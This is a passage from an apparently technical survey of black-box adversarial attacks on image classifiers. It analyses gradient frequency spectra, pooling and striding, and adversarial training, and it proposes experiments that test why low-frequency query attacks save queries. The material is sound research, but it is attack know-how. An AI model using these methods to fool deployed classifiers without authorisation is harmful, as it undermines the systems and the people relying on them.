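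On one network, the attack learned to choose black and white squares about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling. Changes that affect all three channels equally therefore succeed more often than average, although an attack restricted to them needed more queries in the single-sign ablation.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) optimises the positions and side lengths of a fixed number of squares using a population of candidate solutions.

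Krone and colleagues' RIBA attack learns a separate sampling distribution for every image instead of using squares. The attacker keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each of 3,072 values, draws a perturbation from them, and enlarges it from 32 × 32 pixels to the size of the image. After each query, the attacker trains a small neural network on all the perturbations tried so far to predict the classifier's response. The attacker then uses these predictions to adjust the means and standard deviations 120 times without further queries.

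RIBA reduces the median on ViT-B/16 from 102 to 79 queries but has a higher mean than the Square Attack. On Inception-v3, it needs more queries than the Square Attack for most images but fewer for the hardest 5%, where it averages 2,069 compared with 2,779. If the hardest 5% are chosen separately for each attack, they account for about 60% of the Square Attack's queries on Inception-v3. Learning from earlier queries can help most on these hard images, because a good random start already succeeds on the easy ones.

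## The measured frequency content of classifier gradients

Researchers with full access to a classifier can compute its gradients and measure their frequency content directly, whereas a black-box attacker can only guess from an attack's success whether the gradients are smoother than random noise.

### Three different spectra

Papers on this subject plot three kinds of spectrum, which look alike but describe different things.

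An image's spectrum describes how much of each spatial frequency it contains. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) applied the Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT, to every photograph in the CIFAR-10 validation set and averaged the magnitudes at each frequency. Most of the content was at low frequencies.

Applying the same transform to the input gradient gives its spectrum. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that this spectrum is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight of each wave. The same holds for any orthonormal set of waves, including the DCT's. Each entry is therefore the slope of the loss that an attacker would measure by adding a little of that wave to the image.

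A Fourier heat map shows how much error a wave of each frequency causes in a classifier. To make one, researchers add one wave of a fixed size to many images, count the misclassifications, and repeat this for every frequency.

A classifier can have jagged gradients even if every training photograph is smooth. For example, the gradient of a linear classifier's score is the same for every image and equals the classifier's weights, which can be jagged. High frequencies can also be useful for classification. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs after removing all but the high frequencies. The networks reached more than 50% accuracy, although people could barely see the remaining detail.

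The gradient spectrum and the heat map are more closely related, since a very small wave changes the loss by its length times the corresponding gradient entry. But heat maps use large waves, for which the loss may be far from linear. An error rate also cannot exceed 100%, so two waves can look equally harmful even if one has a much larger gradient entry. A heat map can therefore show which frequencies are harmful, but not what share of the gradient's energy (its squared length) they hold.

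### The error from a single wave

Yin and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 on the whole ImageNet validation set. They added the wave to each colour channel independently, with an L2 length of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. If these lengths are per channel, the waves peak at about 45 and 25 brightness levels out of 255.

Both networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some of these waves reduced accuracy to below 30%. The ImageNet map covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, which go up to 31 cycles across 224 pixels, or 0.14 cycles per pixel. Along either axis, every wave on the map takes at least seven pixels to repeat, so attacks that use coarse patterns can cover much of the sensitive region.

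Yin and colleagues also mapped the full ImageNet spectrum, using waves with a norm of 40. The error rate was at least 95% in a large area around the lowest frequencies, so close to 100% that the map cannot show where sensitivity peaks within that area. The highest-frequency waves apparently caused fewer errors.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, found a clearer peak. They added the same wave to all three colour channels and measured the fool ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes. For four ImageNet networks, with waves of up to 20 brightness levels, the fool ratio was highest at middle frequencies, and the networks were relatively robust to the highest frequencies. This fits the experiments in which random tiles and random cosine noise also worked best at an intermediate scale.

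Tsuzuku and Sato then chose the wave with the highest average fool ratio and used it on all four networks. The table compares this wave with random noise under the same L-infinity bounds.

| Network | Noise, 10 levels | Wave, 10 levels | Noise, 20 levels | Wave, 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 68.5% |
| VGG16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 19.7% | 76.3% |
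| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 16.7% | 63.5% |

The wave's L2 norm is slightly larger than the noise's, by a factor of √(3/2), or about 1.22, if the noise is uniform within the bound. This difference cannot account for the gap, because even noise of twice the size fools far fewer images than the wave does at 10 levels. Selection did favor the wave, since Tsuzuku and Sato searched for the best frequency but not for the best noise pattern.

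The harmful frequencies differ between datasets and architectures. On CIFAR-100, the most effective wave for each network fooled VGG on 95.8% of images and a Wide ResNet on 93.7%, compared with about 26% for noise. A network without convolutions, trained on the same datasets, was mostly not unusually sensitive to any frequency. This suggests that convolution is a cause of the sensitivity, not just the statistics of photographs.

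Tsuzuku and Sato also compared perturbations that follow the sign of the gradient with the heat maps for small images. The perturbations were concentrated at the frequencies that caused the most errors, so the gradient and the heat maps broadly agree for these images, even though the waves in the heat maps are large.

### How convolution and downsampling shape the gradient

When the input to a convolution is a wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency, with a different strength and phase. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that in a stack of convolutional layers, the input direction with the largest effect on the output can always be a single wave. The proof assumes that the layers are linear, that filters wrap around at the image edges, and that no layer skips positions.

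Real networks skip positions because they reduce the resolution as they process an image. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second position in each direction. Waves of 0.05 and 0.45 cycles per pixel have the same values at every second pixel, so they become indistinguishable to later layers. A network that responds to one also responds to the other, unless the layer's filter has already weakened the faster wave. Tsuzuku and Sato show that with a stride of s, the directions to which a network is most sensitive combine up to s² such indistinguishable waves.

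The same process adds high frequencies to the gradient. To compute a gradient, the chain rule works backwards from the loss to the image, so every layer that reduced the resolution now has to increase it. Suppose the gradient on the coarse grid equals 1 everywhere, which is as smooth as possible. There are several ways for it to reach the finer grid:

- If the layer only kept every second position, those positions receive 1 and the others receive 0. In each 2 × 2 group of pixels, one entry is 1 and three are 0. A quarter of the squared length is a uniform pattern, and the other three quarters alternate at every pixel, at the highest possible frequency.
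- Average pooling, which replaces each 2 × 2 group with its mean, gives every pixel ¼. The gradient stays uniform.
- Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group, passes the whole gradient to the pixel that had that value. The uniform share is again a quarter, but the rest is irregular because the position of the largest value varies.
- In a convolution with filters three pixels wide and a stride of 2, filters cover the pixels unevenly. Along each direction, pixels alternately lie under one filter position and under two, which can produce a checkerboard even if the filter weights are smooth.

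Measurements on trained networks agree with this account. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues studied gradients as explanations of which parts of an image a classifier relies on. They traced the gradient back through a ResNet-50 layer by layer and recorded how quickly its Fourier magnitudes fell with frequency. High-frequency content jumped at the downsampling steps between blocks and changed little within each block. The gradients also had visible checkerboard patterns.

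An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar profile, so this high-frequency content does not depend on training. Much of it disappeared when Muzellec and colleagues replaced both max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling. In VGG16, they found the same jumps at max-pooling layers, while the trained convolutions in between smoothed the gradient. Max-pooling with a stride of 1, which does not lower the resolution, added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

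Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the high frequencies in the gradient matter. They removed them and used the remaining gradient to predict how a perturbation would change the network's output. Even with very strong filtering, the prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient and well below that of a shuffled gradient or no gradient at all. They conclude that the high frequencies are mostly noise, but whether the test supports this depends on the perturbation. If the perturbation is smooth, the high frequencies in the gradient have almost no effect on the prediction, whether or not they accurately describe the network. The test therefore does not measure the captured share.

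### Activations, architectures and transformers

The activation function affects the spectrum too. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient can change abruptly between neighbouring positions when one unit is active and the next is not. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how much the corner of the ReLU was smoothed. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet), sharper corners gave gradients with more power at high frequencies.

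Several spectra in this experiment had spikes at middle frequencies, and some rose again at the highest frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues summarise each spectrum by its expected frequency, the integral of frequency times power. Their definition does not divide by total power, so this number also grows when the gradient gets larger without changing shape, which makes the spectra themselves better evidence of smoothness.

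Jiang and Chen (2026) compared architectures more recently in *The Scissors Effect*, a study of attacks that transfer from one network to another. They averaged the logarithm of 1 plus the gradient's Fourier magnitude over rings of equal frequency, then calculated the share of the summed averages that came from the outer half of the rings. A flat spectrum gives a share of about 0.5.

| Network | High-frequency ratio |
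|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.37 |
| Mean of standard networks | 0.48 |
| Mean of adversarially trained networks | 0.28 |

The vision transformer has a smoother gradient than the ResNet. Muzellec and colleagues also describe transformer gradients as smoother, and attribute this to the absence of max-pooling and striding. The step that cuts an image into patches is in fact a convolution with a stride of 16, but its filters are also 16 pixels wide, so they cover every pixel exactly once. Within a patch, the gradient is a mixture of the learned filters, so it is only as smooth as they are.

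Smooth attacks could still work on ResNet-50 despite its ratio of 0.55, because a gradient with a ratio above 0.5 can hold a disproportionate share of its energy in slow waves. The logarithm greatly reduces the influence of strong waves. A wave of magnitude 100 has 10,000 times the energy of a wave of magnitude 1 but counts less than seven times as much in the ratio. Jiang and Chen chose the logarithm so that dominant low frequencies would not hide the rest. ResNet-50's spectrum must still rise somewhere at higher frequencies, as checkerboards would cause it to, because a spectrum that fell steadily with frequency could not give a ratio above 0.5.

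Averaging could also raise the ratio, because Jiang and Chen's ring profiles describe the average gradient of a batch of images. If they averaged before applying the Fourier transform, patterns that depend on the image would partly cancel. A checkerboard caused by strided convolutions could cancel less, because it stays in the same place on the pixel grid.

### Why a gradient full of fast waves still rewards smoothness

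Low-frequency attacks can save queries even when most of a gradient's energy lies at high frequencies, because there are far more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones. The lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction makes up only one sixteenth of all waves, so the rest can together hold most of the energy even if each one holds little.

For a subspace of cosine waves, the predicted saving αd/m is the gradient's average energy per wave inside the subspace divided by its average energy per wave overall.

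The way a paper plots its spectrum can hide a concentration of energy at low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues sum the power in each ring of frequencies and divide by the total. Outer rings contain more waves, so even a gradient of pure noise would give a spectrum that rises with frequency across most of the range, whereas averaging the power within each ring would give a flat one. They find that standard ImageNet networks are sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, and that the pattern is consistent from image to image. With ring totals, a spectrum spread evenly over that range means that low-frequency waves hold more energy each than high-frequency ones.

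In the downsampling example, an extreme case, keeping every second position turned a uniform gradient into one with three quarters of its energy at the highest possible frequency. Tiles of 6×6 pixels still capture the remaining quarter with only one thirty-sixth of the dimensions, so the predicted saving is ninefold.

For a more realistic estimate, we can start from Li and colleagues' measurement that a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions captured 25% of the gradient's squared length. Assume that the energy per wave follows a power law in frequency. To match the measurement, it must be inversely proportional to frequency, so that doubling the frequency halves the energy. The captured share of a block of low-frequency cosines is then

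α = √(m/d),

and the saving is √(d/m). The table applies this to other subspaces. These are original estimates, not published measurements, except for the 25% they are based on.

| Subspace | Share of dimensions | Estimated captured share | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| slowest half of the waves in each direction | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| slowest quarter | 6.3% | 25% (measured) | 4 |
| slowest eighth | 1.6% | 12.5% | 8 |
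| six-pixel tiles | 2.8% | about 14% | about 5 |

The tile estimate weights each frequency by the share that remains after averaging over a tile, so it is slightly below the 17% for a set of cosines with the same number of dimensions. The estimate corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.37 between a gradient and its tiled version, compared with 0.17 by chance.

In this model, half of the gradient's energy lies outside the lowest-frequency half of the waves in each direction, and a plot of the gradient would look noisy. Restricting the search to those low-frequency waves should still save a factor of 2, close to the factor of 1.8 that Guo and colleagues measured with low-frequency NES.

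The estimates for the smallest subspaces are the least reliable. The power law assigns the most energy to the slowest waves, but the heat maps show that networks are less sensitive to these than to somewhat faster ones. The true share captured by the slowest eighth could therefore be well below 12.5%. The estimates also come from a single measurement, and gradients vary between architectures.

Searching low frequencies may not save queries on small images. Yin and colleagues used PGD to attack a standard CIFAR-10 network and found that the perturbations were spread uniformly over all frequencies. If the gradient's energy were spread just as evenly, low-frequency waves would hold only their proportionate share of it, and searching them would save no queries. This would explain why SimBA needed about as many queries with cosines as with pixels on CIFAR-10. However, PGD perturbations are not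 gradients, and if each step follows the sign of the gradient, taking the sign adds high frequencies.

### Adversarial training makes gradients smoother

Adversarial training changes the spectrum considerably. Yin and colleagues repeated the PGD attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture. The perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. The attack used the same images for both networks, so the smoothness of the perturbations must depend on the model as well as the image.

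The heat maps also showed that adversarial training made the network much more robust to fast waves but slightly less robust to the slowest ones. Training on images with added Gaussian noise had a similar effect. When Yin and colleagues added noise made of only the slowest waves, the standard network had less than half the error rate of either the adversarially trained network or the one trained on Gaussian noise.

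The ratios that Jiang and Chen report, 0.48 for standard networks and 0.28 for adversarially trained ones, also suggest that adversarially trained networks have lower-frequency gradients. A low-frequency subspace should therefore capture a larger share of the gradient on these networks. This does not make them easier to attack, because adversarial training also reduces how much the loss can rise within the perturbation bound.

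## Tests that separate frequency from dimension, locality and step size

Smooth attacks should need fewer queries when gradients have extra energy at low frequencies, but switching from pixels to tiles also leaves the attacker with fewer values to find. In many attacks, each change also stays within one part of the image, or moves every pixel it touches by as much as the perturbation bound allows. Any of these factors could reduce the number of queries, so a test of one has to hold the others fixed.

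| Explanation for the saving | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| fewer dimensions | number of dimensions, in random subspaces | optimiser, step length, mix of frequencies |
| low frequencies | frequencies in the subspace | optimiser, step length, number of dimensions, spread over the image |
| localised changes | whether a change covers one area or the whole image | optimiser, step length, subspace |
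| full-strength steps | step length | optimiser, subspace |

### What a fair control involves

For a linear loss, searching a random subspace saves no queries in itself, but some optimisers must do more work as the number of dimensions grows. CMA-ES, for example, has to learn a covariance matrix. The right control for a smooth subspace is therefore a random subspace of the same dimension, searched by the same optimiser.

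Theory also suggests that random subspaces are not enough. *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) studies direct search, in which the attacker tries steps along a set of directions and keeps one that improves the loss by enough. For an image with n values, the best known bound on the number of queries the ordinary method needs is proportional to n². Searching a new random subspace of small, fixed dimension in every round reduces the bound to one proportional to n, but no choice of subspace size removes the dependence on n. These are worst-case bounds, so they are a poor guide to typical query counts.

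Royer also tests low-rank perturbations, which are sums of a few patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. Low rank reduces the number of variables without fixing the frequency, since the values in the columns and rows can alternate at any rate. His first results, on 75 CIFAR-10 images, compare optimisers and ranks but don't compare smooth perturbations with jagged ones.

A subspace can also capture much of the gradient without being smooth. In the main version of their attack, Yan and colleagues search the subspace spanned by the input gradients of a few reference models. They report that this greatly reduces the number of queries, even when they trained those models on a small, separate dataset. Choosing low frequencies is therefore only one way to raise the captured share in the formula αd/m.

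Locality can vary within a single subspace. On a grid of eight-pixel tiles, an attacker can change one tile at a time or add a random mixture of all the tiles. The captured share is the same in both cases, but the change per pixel differs. A step with an L2 length of 0.2 changes one tile by 6.4 brightness levels, but a whole 224 × 224 channel by only about 0.23 levels. An experiment can match either the L2 length or the change per pixel, but not both. The Square Attack's ablation matched the change per pixel, since every version used values of +ε or −ε.

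Step length needs checking even when an optimiser is free to take small steps. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) describes an early version of its attack, which uses the general-purpose optimiser BOBYQA. The attacker fits a linear model to 51 queries on 50 variables, then moves to the model's predicted best point within a limited distance. This distance starts at a third of the allowed range, and the attack usually reaches a corner of the box within five steps. Comparing this attack with one that searches only corners would therefore reveal little about step length.

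### Low-frequency waves against random vectors

The closest existing test of frequency at a fixed dimension is a label-only experiment in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021). The attacker uses Bayesian optimisation to search over the weights of a few hundred low-frequency Fourier waves. This method fits a Gaussian process to the replies so far and uses it to choose the next query. As a control, Shukla and colleagues replaced the waves with random vectors. They attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L2 bound of 20 and a cap of 1,000 queries.

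| Directions | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine waves | 3 × 18 × 18 = 972 | 64.38% | 54.25 |
| sine waves | 3 × 18 × 18 = 972 | 63.74% | 45.72 |
| cosine and sine waves | 3 × 12 × 12 × 2 = 864 | 66.67% | 54.97 |
| random vectors | 3 × 18 × 18 = 972 | 33.33% | 48.25 |

The dimensions match closely. The sine version actually has 969 dimensions, because a sine wave of frequency zero is zero everywhere, and the combined version has 11% fewer than the cosine version. The combined version also has a lower frequency cutoff. Its highest-frequency wave along either axis repeats about every 20 pixels, compared with 13 for the cosines alone, so its slightly higher success rate could come from the lower frequencies rather than from combining the two kinds of wave. The difference could also be chance. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of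 786, and the standard error for a sample of that size is about 1.7 percentage points.

The gap of at least 30 points between the waves and the random vectors is far too large to be chance. Locality can't explain it either, since both kinds of pattern cover the whole image. The mean query counts are similar only because they leave out failures, and the random vectors succeeded on fewer and presumably easier images. Shukla and colleagues do not specify how they scaled the random vectors, so the two kinds of perturbation could differ in length unless the vectors have length 1.

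This attack also gives the optimiser very little information. The attacker scores a query 0 if the predicted class changes and −1 if it does not, and stops at the first 0. Until then every score is −1, so the Gaussian process has no differences in score to learn from. It can only steer the search away from perturbations that resemble earlier ones, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge. In 972 dimensions, random perturbations rarely resemble each other anyway, so the attack should behave much like drawing random patterns until one works.

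If so, the experiment mainly measures how sensitive the network is to each kind of pattern. For a linear loss, a random mixture of random vectors has the same typical effect as unstructured noise of the same length, however few vectors are mixed. Tsuzuku and Sato found that one draw of noise of roughly this strength changed ResNet-50's prediction on 16% of images, so a success rate of 33% after up to 1,000 draws is unsurprising. The power law fitted to Li and colleagues' measurement gives these slow waves about six times the average energy per wave. A mixture of them should therefore affect the loss about 2.5 times as strongly as noise, which could easily account for the higher success rate.

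The L-infinity version of the attack also resembles random sampling. It uses an enlarged grid of blocks and starts from standard normal random numbers. Clipping these to a bound of 0.05 would set about 96% of them to exactly +0.05 or −0.05, which is nearly the same as randomly assigning one of those two values to each tile. On Inception-v3 the attack succeeded on 44% of the images, not far above the 38% for Meunier and colleagues' tiled sampling, which does not use the classifier's outputs.

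Shukla and colleagues then compared the waves with the blocks on ResNet-50 under both bounds. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

| Bound | Fourier waves | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.05 | 59.16%, 55.72 | 67.48%, 45.94 |
| L2, 20 | 66.67%, 54.97 | 59.54%, 50.71 |

Shukla and colleagues describe both subspaces as having 972 dimensions, although the L2 result for waves is identical to that of the 864-dimensional version above. Both are smooth, so frequency is unlikely to explain why the ranking reverses. They suggest that each method does best under the norm that it preserves. A sum of many waves has a few high peaks, so scaling it down until the highest is 0.05 leaves a typical pixel changed by only about 0.015, whereas blocks can use the full 0.05 everywhere. How much of the bound a pattern uses can therefore shift the success rate by several points,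 even between two low-frequency patterns.

The random control does not show which frequencies work best, because random vectors contain all frequencies equally and the experiment does not test middle or high frequencies separately. The experiment also has no run in the full image space, so it does not show whether the random vectors benefited from having fewer dimensions.

### Random groups of pixels against blocks

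Another control keeps the number of variables fixed but changes which pixels each one sets. In the block version, each variable sets the value of one square of pixels, and in the random version, it sets the value of the same number of pixels scattered over the image. Both versions have the same dimension and allow the same change per pixel, but only the block version is spatially smooth.

While developing the BOBYQA attack, Ughi and colleagues tried blocks, scattered groups and linear interpolation between grid points. They chose blocks because they found the alternatives "not to be appreciably better". This rules out a large advantage for scattered groups, but scattered groups could still be much worse. They published no success curves for the comparison, so it doesn't show how many queries the blocks saved.

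Ughi and colleagues' later study of five attacks allows only an indirect comparison. They classify the Square Attack, the parsimonious attack and their own attack as using blocks, and describe GenAttack and a Frank–Wolfe method as using variations of random groups. GenAttack repeatedly recombines the best members of a population of perturbations, while the Frank–Wolfe method estimates gradients along random directions and adds momentum. In targeted attacks on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with a bound of 0.05, the Square Attack succeeded on 1.66 times as many images as Frank–Wolfe. GenAttack had the lowest success rate in every setting except ImageNet with a bound of 0.1, where it beat Frank–Wolfe. On CIFAR-10 with very small bounds, Frank–Wolfe was comparable to the attacks that use blocks.

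This pattern fits the smoothness explanation, since blocks should help less on small images, but the attacks that use blocks also differ greatly from one another. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 0.05, the Square Attack succeeded on 97% of the targets within 1,000 queries, the parsimonious attack on 94% and the BOBYQA attack on 88%. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, the parsimonious attack reached 33%, BOBYQA 24% and the Square Attack 7%. If the optimiser can change the success rate by a factor of nearly five among attacks that all use blocks, a factor of 1.66 between attacks with different optimisers is weak evidence about blocks.

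Ughi and colleagues also ran the three block attacks with single pixels, but their purpose was to imitate defences that limit where an attacker can change the image. They allowed changes only to the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pixels with the highest local contrast. The Square Attack used squares one pixel wide, the parsimonious attack used its finest grid, and the BOBYQA attack used no blocks. At large bounds, the Square Attack and the parsimonious attack performed almost the same. At a bound of 0.05, the parsimonious attack was more efficient, although the Square Attack had been more efficient at that bound when both could use blocks anywhere.

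The Square Attack's lead may therefore depend more on its squares than on random search itself. This is weak evidence, because the pixel limit changed the task as well as the block size. On ImageNet, none of the three attacks succeeded on any image within 15,000 queries under the same limit, perhaps because 1,000 pixels are too few.

### Frequency bands with white-box access

Do low-frequency attacks work because they leave out high frequencies, or because they shrink the search space? Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by restricting a white-box attack to different bands of cosine waves. The attack follows the sign of an accumulated gradient for one or ten steps, and a mask removes every wave outside the chosen band from the perturbation. (Ughi and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that high-frequency perturbations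 are the most effective, but it reports the opposite.)

On ImageNet images 299 pixels wide, each mask kept n × n waves per colour channel, with n set to 256, 128, 64 or 32. The low mask kept the lowest-frequency waves and the high mask kept the highest. The middle mask removed equal numbers of low-frequency and high-frequency waves. The random mask kept whole rows and columns of the grid of wave weights, and Sharma and colleagues averaged its results over three draws. The table gives the frequency ranges implied by how the masks were built, using the higher of each wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies.

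| Band | Cycles per pixel, n = 128 | Cycles per pixel, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.05 |
| middle | 0.32 to 0.38 | about 0.35 |
| high | 0.45 to 0.50 | almost 0.50 |
| random | all | all |

Against NasNet-Large, an ImageNet network without defences, the low band did better than the other three, but the unrestricted attack did best. Low-frequency perturbations also brought no improvement when Sharma and colleagues created adversarial examples on one undefended network and used them against another. These perturbations helped mainly against defended networks.

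The comparison among bands is fair because the bands have equal numbers of dimensions, the attack is the same, and none of the perturbations is local. Masking could make the perturbations differ slightly in length. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, a single sign step keeps at least 64% of its squared length after masking, so the lengths differ by at most a factor of 1.25. The ranking is therefore good evidence that the low band captured more of NasNet's gradient than the other bands did.

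However, it leaves a wide gap in the frequencies. There are many more fast waves than slow ones, so a mask halfway through the waves, ordered from slowest to fastest, lies well above the middle of the frequency range. With n = 32, no mask concentrates on the waves between 0.05 and 0.35 cycles per pixel. The gap includes many of the frequencies that did the most damage in Yin and colleagues' heat maps, which covered frequencies up to 0.14. Even if a network were most sensitive at 0.1 cycles per pixel, the low mask could still beat the middle one.

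On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues ran a white-box attack on an adversarially trained network, limiting changes to 8 brightness levels. The network's error rate was 12.9% without an attack and 54.6% under the unrestricted attack. Restricting the attack to the lowest-frequency waves in each channel weakened it, with error rates of 46.4% for 16 × 16 waves, 37.0% for 8 × 8 and 26.5% for 4 × 4. The 4 × 4 attack used 48 of the 3,072 dimensions and caused about a third as many additional errors as the unrestricted attack.

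### Why a restriction can hurt one attacker and help another

Restricting the search to a subspace can only discard information for a white-box attacker, who already has the whole gradient, but a query attacker has to estimate the gradient, and the restriction can improve that estimate by more than it discards. The table gives the cosine between the estimated and true gradients for an image with 268,203 values. The low-frequency subspace has one sixteenth of the dimensions and captures 25% of the gradient's squared length, and the random subspace has the same dimension. The measured directions are all perpendicular to each other, and the attacker recovers exactly the part of the gradient that lies in their span.

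| Directions measured | Full space | Low-frequency subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| 16,763 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 67,051 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 268,203 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The restriction doubles the cosine for an NES batch of 25 directions (first row) but halves it for a white-box attacker (last row). Estimates in both subspaces stop improving after 16,763 directions. The full space reaches the same cosine as the low-frequency subspace at αd, or about 67,000 directions for a single gradient estimate, which is far more than any practical query attack uses.

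The low-frequency subspace beats the random one in every row. When two subspaces have the same dimension, the one that captures more of the gradient is better for both white-box and query attackers. The white-box ranking of frequency bands should therefore also hold for query attacks, but the unrestricted attack's white-box lead should not.

Restricting the search also helps less under a tight perturbation bound. Shukla and colleagues tested this indirectly by restricting Sign-OPT, an earlier label-only attack, to low-frequency waves. On ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries, the restriction raised the success rate from 43.5% to 56.0% at an L2 bound of 20, from 24.7% to 29.3% at 10, and only from 13.7% to 14.0% at 5. On Inception-v3, it raised the rate from 22.8% to 34.8% at 20 and did not change it at 5. The experiment changes frequency and dimension together, so it cannot separate their effects,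 but it suggests that the benefit of smooth search depends heavily on the bound.

Sharma and colleagues found one case in which restricting frequency helped a white-box attacker. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the low-frequency attack beat the unrestricted one when both took a single step of 16 brightness levels. This cannot happen with a linear loss if the masked perturbation stays within the bound, so the loss must curve over that distance. The low-frequency part of the gradient may stay accurate over a longer distance than the high-frequency part. If so, smoothness would help most in attacks that take large steps, and frequency and step size would not reduce the number of queries independently.

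### The missing experiment

None of the query attacks described so far varies the frequency band while keeping the dimension fixed. For instance, when Reza and colleagues varied the cutoff in the 2025 attack GSBA-K, they changed both the number of waves and their frequencies. The missing comparison would use one optimiser and one step size on several subspaces of equal dimension.

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the subspaces below can be matched exactly in dimension. The cosine waves in each direction are numbered from 0, as before, and a wave's larger index determines its band. Each subspace then has 784 dimensions per channel, or 2,352 in total. The predicted savings are calculated from the power law fitted to Li and colleagues' measurement.

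| Subspace | Cycles per pixel | Predicted captured share | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine waves 0 to 27 | 0 to 0.06 | 12.5% | 8 |
| cosine waves 45 to 52 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 3.6% | 2.3 |
| cosine waves 96 to 99 | 0.21 to 0.22 | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| cosine waves 195 and 196 | 0.44 | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| tiles 8 pixels wide | mostly below 0.06 | about 10% | about 7 |
| scattered groups of 64 pixels | all | 1.6% | 1 |
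| random directions | all | 1.6% | 1 |

If a smaller search space were enough to save queries, all seven subspaces would beat the full space by similar factors. If low frequencies are responsible, the savings should fall from the first row to the fourth, and the two random subspaces should do no better than the full space. Based on the heat maps, the second band may also do better than the power law predicts, and perhaps even beat the first.

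NES under an L2 bound would be a suitable optimiser. Each probe is a random mixture of all the directions in the subspace, so no version makes localised changes, even the one that uses tiles. The attacker should move a fixed L2 distance along the estimate itself, because taking its sign would add frequencies from outside the band. Every run should start from the unaltered image, as stripes or random tiles would let some attacks succeed before the search begins. The number of directions per estimate should also stay the same, and well below 2,352.

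White-box access to the test network would make the results much easier to interpret. The researchers could calculate the captured share for each image and subspace, predict the reduction in queries, and compare it with the number of queries the attack needs. They could also run a white-box attack inside each subspace to find out which images have an adversarial perturbation there. If an image has none, the black-box attack's failure on it is not evidence of an inefficient search. Query counts should cover the same images for every subspace, with each failure counted at the query cap.

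Two additions would test the remaining explanations, locality and step size. To test locality, an attack that tries one direction at a time, such as SimBA, could search the tile subspace twice with the same L2 step length, once using single tiles and once using orthogonal mixtures of all the tiles. To test step size, researchers could repeat the main comparison with longer probes and steps. If the lowest-frequency waves gained a larger lead, that would support the idea that smooth directions stay useful over longer distances.
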